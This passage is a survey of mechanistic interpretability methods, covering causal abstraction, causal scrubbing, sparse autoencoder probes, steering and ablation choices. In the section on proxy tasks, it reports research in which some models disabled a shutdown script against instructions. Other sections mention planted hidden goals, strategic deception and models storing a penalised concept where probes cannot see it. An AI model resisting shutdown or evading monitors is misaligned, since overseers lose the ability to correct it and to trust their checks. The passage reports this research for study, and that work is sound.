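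A list of feature pairs explains an attention score but not the whole pattern, since a head may attend to one word because that word's score is high or because the other words' scores are low. The scores at every position are available, but people still have to find the important negative ones by hand. Error nodes also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they hid much of how the model had worked out which option was correct. The graph did show that the model's choice depended on "correct answer" features at the right option, and moving these features to another option changed the answer.

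Several groups have continued this work. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for low-dimensional signals, written by earlier components, that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides a head's query-key space into parts that match concepts such as semantic categories. It then calculates how much each part adds to an attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained.

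Another approach replaces the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which breaks attention layers into many sparse units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa units with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The graphs have separate attention nodes, each listing the feature pairs that made it attend where it did.

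Changing the model itself may also help. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that its attention becomes sparse. On a prompt about the opposite of "large", five key–query pairs in late layers carried 80% of the attribution from the features for "large" to the answer "small". The result agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for antonyms, but it describes the retrained model, and the original may have used many more heads for the same computation.

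Researchers still use the simpler graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) both calculate edges with the attention patterns frozen, so their graphs have the same gap.

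## Causal abstraction and stated assumptions

A circuit diagram or an attribution graph shows which parts of a model affect an output and how they connect. Researchers then usually describe in words what each part does, but a verbal description can fit several different computations. Some researchers therefore think a claim about a mechanism should name an algorithm that correctly predicts the network's output after many different interventions. Others add that researchers should state the assumptions that connect their experiments to the claim.

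### Swapping a subtotal

The basic test of an algorithm against a network is the *interchange intervention*. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with an imaginary network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then add the third to the subtotal. To test whether the network does the same, a researcher would:

1. Write down the algorithm and name its intermediate step: S = x + y, then output = S + z.
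2. Choose a location in the network, L, that might hold S.
3. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at L with its value on a source input, (4, 5, 6).
4. Make the matching change in the algorithm, by setting S to 4 + 5 = 9, and compare the two outputs.

The algorithm now outputs 9 + 3 = 12. On the network's side, this is ordinary activation patching, except that the researcher has an exact prediction, 12, which differs from the right answers to the two inputs, 6 and 15.

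A single match is still weak evidence, and these numbers can't even show which subtotal L holds. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them gives 12. A source such as (4, 0, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 7 |
| y + z | 12 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
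| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs, and so a million ordered pairs. If every pair matches, and the location that holds z passes the same test, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the general condition, which must hold for every input x and every intervention i:

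τ(network on x after i) = algorithm on τ(x) after τ(i)

Here τ translates values inside the network into values of the algorithm's variables.

Even a perfect match doesn't show whether L holds the sum of x and y or holds them separately. If L held them separately and a later layer added all three numbers, every swap would give the same result.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) call this approach "what-then-where" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, because the researcher first chooses an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. Wang and colleagues worked in the opposite order when they traced the names circuit in GPT-2 small. They first found heads that mattered and then worked out what those heads did.

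### Partial matches

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried interchange interventions on a BERT model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers, as in "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT classified 88% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 46% for a BiLSTM. The candidate algorithm works out how corresponding phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences, relate and then combines these relations into an answer.

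For each relation, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the model had classified correctly and tested swaps between all one million ordered pairs at each location they considered. They reported the largest set of examples within which every swap matched the algorithm, rather than an average score. For almost every relation, BERT's set included a substantial share of the 1,000 examples, while the BiLSTM's sets were much smaller.

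This suggests that the two models differ, but it is limited evidence about BERT's algorithm. The researchers found each set by searching the results, and a set needed only one pair for which the swap should have changed the answer. They also tested the relations one at a time, so the experiment does not show that BERT runs the whole algorithm. Still, the swaps were far more selective than a classifier, which could decode the relation between the objects from nearly every location. Only a few locations held the relation in a form that affected the answer as the algorithm predicted.

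### Variables spread across neurons

A failed swap may mean that the network doesn't use the algorithm, or only that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only when both are 1. With rounded weights, it computes:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where anything above zero means "true"

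The network gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose a researcher thinks h₁ holds the first input, and tests this with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1). Swapping in the source's first input gives the algorithm two 1s, so it outputs "true". In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 and h₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

This is the only failure among the 16 pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 15/16, or 94%. But on 12 of those pairs the swap shouldn't change the answer, and on the other four the network gets three right. A high IIA can therefore come largely from swaps that test very little.

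The algorithm is correct here, but each of the two neurons mixes both inputs. Rotating (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates. Swapping these coordinates instead of the neurons passes the test on all 16 pairs.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. It repeats these steps for many pairs of inputs:

1. Rotate the activations from the base run and the source run with the same matrix.
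2. Replace some coordinates of the rotated base activations with those from the source.
3. Rotate the result back, let the network continue from there, and compare its output with the algorithm's.
4. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent to bring the two outputs closer.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on two tasks with obvious algorithms. In one, a small network judged whether (w = x) = (y = z), which is true when both pairs contain equal items or both contain unequal items. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "dog" instead of "mammal". DAS found alignments with 100% IIA on both tasks.

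The question left open by the addition example also arose in the language model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues could divide the part of the model that seemed to hold the relation between the two words into one piece for each word, so the model had stored the words there, not the relation. They could not divide the equality network's variables this way, which is good evidence that the network computes the two equalities before comparing them.

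Researchers using the original DAS had to find by trial how many coordinates each variable needs. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) changed the method so that the search learns this number. They applied this version to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and found alignments with algorithms with two true-or-false variables. DAS chooses the alignment that produces the best match, so a high score partly reflects the search itself. If there is no limit on the form of the alignment, a search can fit any algorithm.

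### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, the researcher changes a variable and predicts the network's new answer. A related test makes changes that should not affect the answer. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) treats a hypothesis as a list of the activations that the researcher can replace without affecting the network's behaviour. To state the hypothesis, the researcher draws one graph of the network's computation and another of the proposed explanation, and specifies which parts correspond.

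In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C doesn't matter. While the network runs on (5, 6, 7), the experimenter considers replacing each component's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4):

| Component | Its value under the hypothesis, on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) | May the experimenter replace it? |
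|---|---|---|
| A | True, true | Yes |
| B | True, false | No |
| D | True, true | Yes |
| C | Irrelevant | Yes, and from any other input too |

The hypothesis also implies that A ignores the second and third numbers, so the experimenter may change those wherever they feed into A.

The full algorithm makes as many of these replacements as it can at once. It draws a reference input and works backwards from the output. For each component that should matter under the hypothesis, it randomly picks another input on which the component should have the same value, then does the same for whatever feeds into that component. For components that shouldn't matter, it picks any input. The network then computes its answer using component values from different inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network's average performance should stay about the same.

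Redwood prefers these replacements to setting activations to zero or to their average, because the hypothesis is only that a component carries no relevant information, which doesn't imply that the network would work normally without it. The researchers applied the test to a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They proposed, for example, that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens.

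A wrong hypothesis can still pass, because the test checks only whether a component groups inputs in the way the hypothesis implies. If A computed "the first number is at most 3" instead, it would sort inputs into the same two groups and pass. Vague hypotheses also pass more easily because they permit fewer replacements. A hypothesis that describes the whole network as one step permits none, so it is certain to pass. Redwood therefore suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while checking how well it still accounts for the behaviour.

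### Stating the question

Naming an algorithm makes a claim precise, but a researcher also has to know which other claims would fit the same results. Joshi and colleagues use three terms from causal inference to address this.

- An *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question. For a head in the names circuit, it might be the average change in logit difference when its output comes from a prompt with unrelated names.
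- An *intervention class* is the set of manipulations needed to estimate that quantity, such as replacing the outputs of single heads.
- An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart.

In the addition example, the source (4, 5, 6) leaves the three possible subtotals in one equivalence class, and the source (4, 0, 9) separates them. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if the evidence, together with the stated assumptions, rules out its other possible values. They then compare what researchers often claim with what each method can support:

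| Method | Common claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training a classifier on activations | The model computes with this concept | The classifier can decode the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | These features are the model's own unique set of concepts | A sparse set of features reconstructs the activations well |
| Automatic description of a feature | The feature stands for the concept in the description | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text |
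| Circuit discovery | This is *the* circuit for the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |
| Steering, or adding a direction to the activations | The model has an internal variable for this concept | Adding the direction changes the behaviour |

To see how common such gaps are, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the evidence and wording of each claim on Pearl's three levels, with some human oversight. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supports.

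That figure is rough. When seven language models repeated the ratings from a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, and their agreement about the wording fell below a threshold the researchers had set in advance. The ratings also didn't account for hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes". The rating instructions put it on the highest level, but the checklist at the end puts it on the lowest. Reclassifying 12 claims that rested only on conventional wording lowered the total to 47%. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers could misunderstand the claims and is not evidence against the findings themselves.

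### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026) make a similar argument in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, writing that "Validation is not identification." A validation score, such as faithfulness or IIA, summarizes the results of an intervention. An identification assumption is a reason to think that those results single out the proposed mechanism. Lin and Liu object to papers that report a validation score as if it supplied that reason.

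They list three assumptions behind causal claims from activation patching:

- *Circuit completeness:* the components under study account for all the causal pathways.
- *Pathway exclusivity:* patching does not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant.
- *Metric sufficiency:* the measure of behaviour captures the causal property that the claim is about.

Lin and Liu cite the names circuit in GPT-2 small as a claim that lacks these statements. Wang and colleagues never set them out as assumptions, but they did engage with parallel pathways, contrary to what Lin and Liu say. They reported both the backup heads and the circuit's failure on the completeness test. An explicit list of assumptions would mainly have helped readers see how those results limit the claim.

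The case for disclosure is stronger for sparse autoencoders. Attributing behaviour to a single learned feature assumes that the learned features are the model's own units and not just one of many possible sets. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, who trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the larger one's features were absent from the smaller one. Earlier papers relied on the assumption without stating it, so they didn't warn readers what such a result would undermine. For causal abstraction, the corresponding assumption is that a method such as DAS finds a real alignment and not an artefact of the optimisation.

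Lin and Liu want any paper that makes a causal claim to:

1. Say in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

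To show that current papers fall short, they first had one person code ten papers they had selected. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some, and none tested an assumption directly. Five presented a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, three did so with caveats, and two clearly distinguished them.

Two people then coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 for the type of claim, 0.52 for whether the paper tested its assumptions, 0.43 for whether it substituted validation for identification, and 0.26 for whether it disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as substituting validation for identification, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

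Lin and Liu regard one result as secure: none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But an abstract can't show whether the main text has such a section, so this result provides almost no information about the papers. The only evidence about main texts comes from the ten hand-picked papers. Lin and Liu acknowledge that neither audit measures the problem's frequency, and say their argument doesn't depend on it.

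### Reporting and pre-registration

Other proposals from 2026 concern when researchers commit to a claim and who checks it. Joshi and colleagues propose a checklist for researchers to record the quantity they measured, the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the conditions they varied, and the models and tasks the claim covers.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026), proposes three stages called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating any test data, and test it on new models. They then intervene on the mechanism with controls and check how the effect varies with the size of the intervention. Finally, they test whether the claim holds in a new setting without adjusting anything to fit it.

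Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network, with a claim about dimensions whose values don't depend on the input. On 300 new networks, the predictions scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 missed their registered thresholds, so the procedure can reject ideas that a researcher thought worth testing. However, it suits claims about a population of networks, and nobody can train hundreds of copies of a large language model for one experiment. A study of a single model could hold out prompts instead, but success would support a claim about that model only.

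Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, focus more on what happens after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can add replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and a system that tracks which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. They warn that a checklist could give a false sense of rigour if people treated passing it as proof of quality.

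### Cost and feasibility

These standards take time and compute. The number of possible swaps grows with the square of the number of examples, which is why the BERT study needed a million swaps for each variable and location. Researchers also need a candidate algorithm before they begin. Addition and equality have obvious ones, but it is much less clear what algorithm to propose for how a model decides whether to refuse an ambiguous request. A Stanford AI Lab article, *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, adds that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss a structure that exists. Joshi and colleagues themselves describe counterfactual guarantees as exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice.

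Lin and Liu also consider the objections that formal disclosure is premature in such a young field and would turn into boilerplate. They reply that papers need only state what their experiments already assume, without adopting a particular causal framework, and that papers without causal claims are exempt. To discourage boilerplate, they want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones.

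Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers who lack the resources for stronger evidence can make a weaker claim, such as "correlates with" instead of "implements". They also argue that stating assumptions explicitly can make some later experiments unnecessary. If sentiment and topic always changed together in the data, a method can't separate the two, and a researcher who knows this can predict that a supposed sentiment feature may fail when only the topic changes.

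These replies are more convincing for disclosure than for causal abstraction. A researcher can say in one sentence that a circuit may be incomplete. DAS and random samples of pairs make an algorithm easier to test, but a researcher still has to propose the algorithm, and some behaviours of large models may not have one short enough for a person to write down.

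## Usefulness as the test of an explanation

A partial account may help someone predict or change what a model does, even if nobody can write down the algorithm behind the behaviour. Supporters of *pragmatic interpretability* want researchers to judge their work mainly by such results. The best-known statement of this view is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 post in which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained why it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks.

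The team gives several reasons for thinking that complete reverse engineering is far off. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave part of every activation unexplained, and there is no sign that this error will go away. Self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning, call tools and work over many turns, so a complete account would have to cover far more than the next word of one sentence. The team sees reverse engineering as one bet among several, and doesn't say that it is impossible or should stop.

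### Proxy tasks

The team instead proposes choosing a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models where success would be real evidence of progress towards a larger goal, such as detecting deception in future models. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only if those fail. A proxy task can also test understanding by checking a prediction that follows from an explanation.

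One of the team's own cases used no internal evidence. In a test environment, a model solves maths problems and learns that the machine will shut down before it has finished. Some models disable the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two incompatible instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. If so, a clearer prompt should fix the behaviour. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied.

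That prediction succeeded, though a stronger instruction might also override a real tendency to resist. The explanation also doesn't cover every model. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

Others have proposed similar standards. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues want to evaluate findings by how far they enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, draws on Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet. In that work, a simple steering vector countered the model's awareness of being tested better than more complex methods did.

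### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

The DeepMind team changed course partly because of its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with few active features, and later decided that this measure was a poor guide to whether the features were useful. A more concrete prediction was that a classifier built from interpretable features should work better on unfamiliar data.

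In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. An ordinary probe learns to classify a prompt from the model's activations at the prompt's last token. For an SAE probe, they converted those activations into SAE features, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on only those. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

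Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone choosing a method for real work. They picked the best of five ordinary methods on validation data, measured its performance on separate test data, and repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best would have favoured SAEs unfairly. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 tasks, but average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding them gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

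They also did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data. One feature that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't respond to the French phrase for "living room".

Kantamneni and colleagues then looked at why an earlier study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study let the probes use every token in the prompt, so they tried the same thing and varied the competition:

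| SAE probe reads | Ordinary probe reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole prompt | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, whichever validates better | Either, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent improvement in the second row therefore disappeared once the ordinary probes could use the whole prompt too.

One positive result was that a single SAE feature revealed ungrammatical sentences that a standard dataset had labelled as grammatical. An ordinary probe could also find such errors, but the SAE feature classified the mislabelled examples considerably better. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a model's true concepts might give only a small advantage in training probes. A poor result on these tasks is therefore a reason not to use SAEs for classification, but much weaker evidence that their features misdescribe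 the model.

### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to write about it, using two Gemma models and 500 concepts for each layer studied. In the steering test, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating lowers it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0.

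| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
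| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model for the concept worked much better than adding an SAE feature to its activations. But the comparison also depended on the automatic labels for SAE features, which supplied the concepts, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow labels explain part of the poor performance. For the smaller Gemma model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version without instruction tuning.

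Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark understated the performance of SAEs. When they selected and labelled features with their own supervised method, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA. This suggests that the choice of features was a large part of the problem. SAEs still trail prompting, which scored well above LoRA in the original comparison, and the need for supervision removes some of the appeal of learning features without labels.

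More recent results still depend on how the SAE is used. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a benchmark for controlling which language Llama-3.1-8B answers in. Steering with a difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same technique applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods intervened at different layers, so the survey doesn't attribute the whole gap to the SAE.

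### Searching for a planted goal

Classification and steering start from a concept the researcher already knows. An *auditing game* instead tests whether researchers can find something they don't know. One group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group tries to work out what the goal is. Because the first group knows the answer, researchers can score the investigation objectively.

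Google DeepMind regards a study of this kind by Marks and colleagues as a test of understanding, and lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. But it also notes that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, because the investigators had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were the obviously suspicious ones used to plant the goal. An investigator who finds the goal in those documents passes the test without learning how the model represents or pursues it.

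A game can measure what internal tools add only if it has comparable teams with and without them, and both have the same access to the training data. Methods that never look inside the model can be hard to beat. The DeepMind team says one such method was state of the art in a related task, getting a model to reveal secret knowledge. The method begins the model's answer with words such as "My secret is" and lets the model continue.

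### Prediction and control without the mechanism

An account can be useful for prediction and control but wrong about the computation. Suppose, for example, that a model that judges film reviews has three internal numbers, a, b and c. It calls a review positive when a + c is above zero. The number a is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, b always equals a, and c is always 0. No later part of the model uses b.

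- *Prediction:* A probe on b predicts every verdict, but changing b has no effect.
- *Control:* Adding 2 to c makes every negative verdict positive, since −1 + 2 = 1, but c plays no part in the model's ordinary verdicts.

The unmodified model uses only a. Someone who wants to predict or change its verdicts can still work with b and c.

The AxBench results show that good prediction does not guarantee good control in real models. Ordinary probes detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than SAE features. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. The directions that best separate two kinds of text are evidently not always the ones that best change what the model writes.

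Joshi and colleagues describe a successful steering vector as a control handle. It may mix several concepts, and other vectors may work equally well. To claim that the vector matches a variable in the model's computation, they want evidence that its effect carries over to other kinds of text and is specific to the intended concept. Ideally, interventions on the vector should also combine with the rest of the computation as a causal abstraction predicts.

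A method can be good enough for one purpose and fail at another. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation that keeps the two classes linearly separable. Steering needs the right group of dimensions for a concept, while editing a particular piece of knowledge needs the individual dimensions.

### When success should carry over

The pragmatic view assumes that success at a proxy task is evidence about something else, usually a future model that nobody can test yet. Joshi and colleagues object that success is evidence only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real target. They cite SAE probes that failed on shifted data because, in their view, the training data hadn't constrained the features enough to determine which would generalise.

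The living-room feature fits this diagnosis. "Mentions a living room" and "mentions a living room in English" make the same predictions on English sentences and differ only on sentences in other languages. But ordinary probes trained on the same examples often generalised better, so the probe's training data can't be the whole explanation. How the SAE divided up the concept must also have mattered.

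Kantamneni and colleagues found the problem by testing on new data, which the DeepMind team also recommends. The team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. It wants researchers to keep looking for ways a method could do well on a proxy but fail at the goal. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their assumptions in advance. Both approaches work only if someone thinks of the relevant difference, such as language. Stating assumptions is more useful when the target is a future model, because researchers can examine them before they can run the test.

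The problem becomes harder if developers train against the measurement. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that penalising a model for activations in a "cat" direction may lead it to store the concept elsewhere if thinking about cats still helps with its training tasks. The probe would then indicate that the penalty had worked, even though the model had kept the concept.

### The case for full understanding

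*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the aim of fully understanding neural networks. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI giving his personal view, argues that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can reveal wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He also expects very advanced AI to differ greatly from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it.

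Gao disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace activations with values simulated from their explanations, or apply causal scrubbing, and check whether the model still performs well. By his account, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. These scores also support the pragmatists' doubts about how close anyone is to success.

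Gao's main evidence of progress is a method for training models whose circuits are sparse. The 26 heads of the names circuit in GPT-2 small have 64 channels each, a total of 1,664. Gao says that half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in the sparse models. The test is also slightly stricter than the one used for the names circuit, because it replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole range of training text instead of the prompts for one task. However, these are new models built to be interpretable, and Gao's view that it should be feasible to extend the approach to existing models is a guess.

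A reader replied to Gao that even one fully reliable answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could invalidate the answer. Weaker arguments might not need that guarantee, but self-repair and negative heads make even those difficult. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic in principle. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. If they are right, an explanation can be correct before anyone finds a use for it.

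Research on mechanisms has also had practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* says that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and that causal abstraction improved steering. Critics of the pragmatic post argued more broadly that nobody could have identified the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it. But the team thinks researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

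Both sides want objective feedback and accept that current explanations are incomplete and current measures imperfect. The DeepMind team says it would welcome a highly complex method, including one from ambitious reverse engineering, if it verifiably worked on an important task. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both posts, argues that each side has seen something important and missed something. The two sides still disagree about how to judge reverse engineering before it is complete. The DeepMind team would judge it by results on practical tasks, while Gao would also count explanations that pass stricter tests of faithfulness, even in small models that nobody uses.

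## How far results depend on the way the intervention is made

Stricter tests of faithfulness help only if their scores reflect the model rather than the experimenter's choices. Ablating an attention head means choosing what replaces its output, which prompts to run and how to measure the effect. These choices can change a circuit's score from good to very poor, and some produce effects that never occur in the intact network.

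### What each kind of ablation removes

Suppose a head writes a single number, 9 when the repeated name is "John" and 11 when it is "Mary". A later layer subtracts 10 and reads the sign, so on a "John" prompt it normally gets −1. Resample ablation uses the head's value on another input. On the "John" prompt, it and the two simpler ablations do the following:

| Ablation | Head's output becomes | Later layer gets |
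|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10, ten times the normal "John" signal |
| Mean | 10 | 0, which is neutral but never occurs in normal use |
| Resample, from a "Mary" prompt | 11 | 1, a normal signal for the wrong name |

The 10 stands for what the head writes on every prompt of this kind, such as a signal that a name comes next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zero ablation removes this shared output, while mean and resample ablation preserve it.

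Researchers call a network state off-distribution if ordinary inputs don't produce it. The model wasn't trained on such states, so its response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. Resampling replaces an attention head's output with the same head's output on a different prompt. The new value is realistic, but the other heads are still responding to the original prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) warn that there may be no input that produces this combination.

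They also found that ablation can have a side effect through layer normalisation. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. If removing a head shortens the stream, S falls to S′, and every remaining contribution grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is what the head adds to the correct token's logit, ignoring any later component that responds to the head. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.15, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.15, or about +0.05, so the ablation makes a helpful head look slightly harmful.

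Rushing and Nanda measured the normalisation factor while ablating a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Zero ablation reduced the factor on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. Only normalisation could have caused this, because no other component received the head's output. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation factor.

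### Corrupted prompts and measures

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda made an early systematic comparison of such choices for activation patching. They corrupted prompts in two ways. *Gaussian noising* adds large random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, while *symmetric token replacement* swaps those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

Earlier work had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it almost disappeared when they replaced tokens instead. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. Some of its height came from patching several neighbouring layers at once, which had 1.4 to 1.75 times the effect of patching each layer separately and adding up the results.

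Their tests on the names task suggest why noise gives different results. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the repeated name reversed the two names' roles, whereas adding noise left the heads' attention split between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' clean values recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement, but only about half after noise, so the noise had evidently disrupted more than the information about which name was repeated. It also made one Duplicate Token Head appear to harm performance.

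Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that results from noise are illusions. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. They still recommend replacement wherever suitable tokens exist, because the corrupted prompt could then occur in ordinary use.

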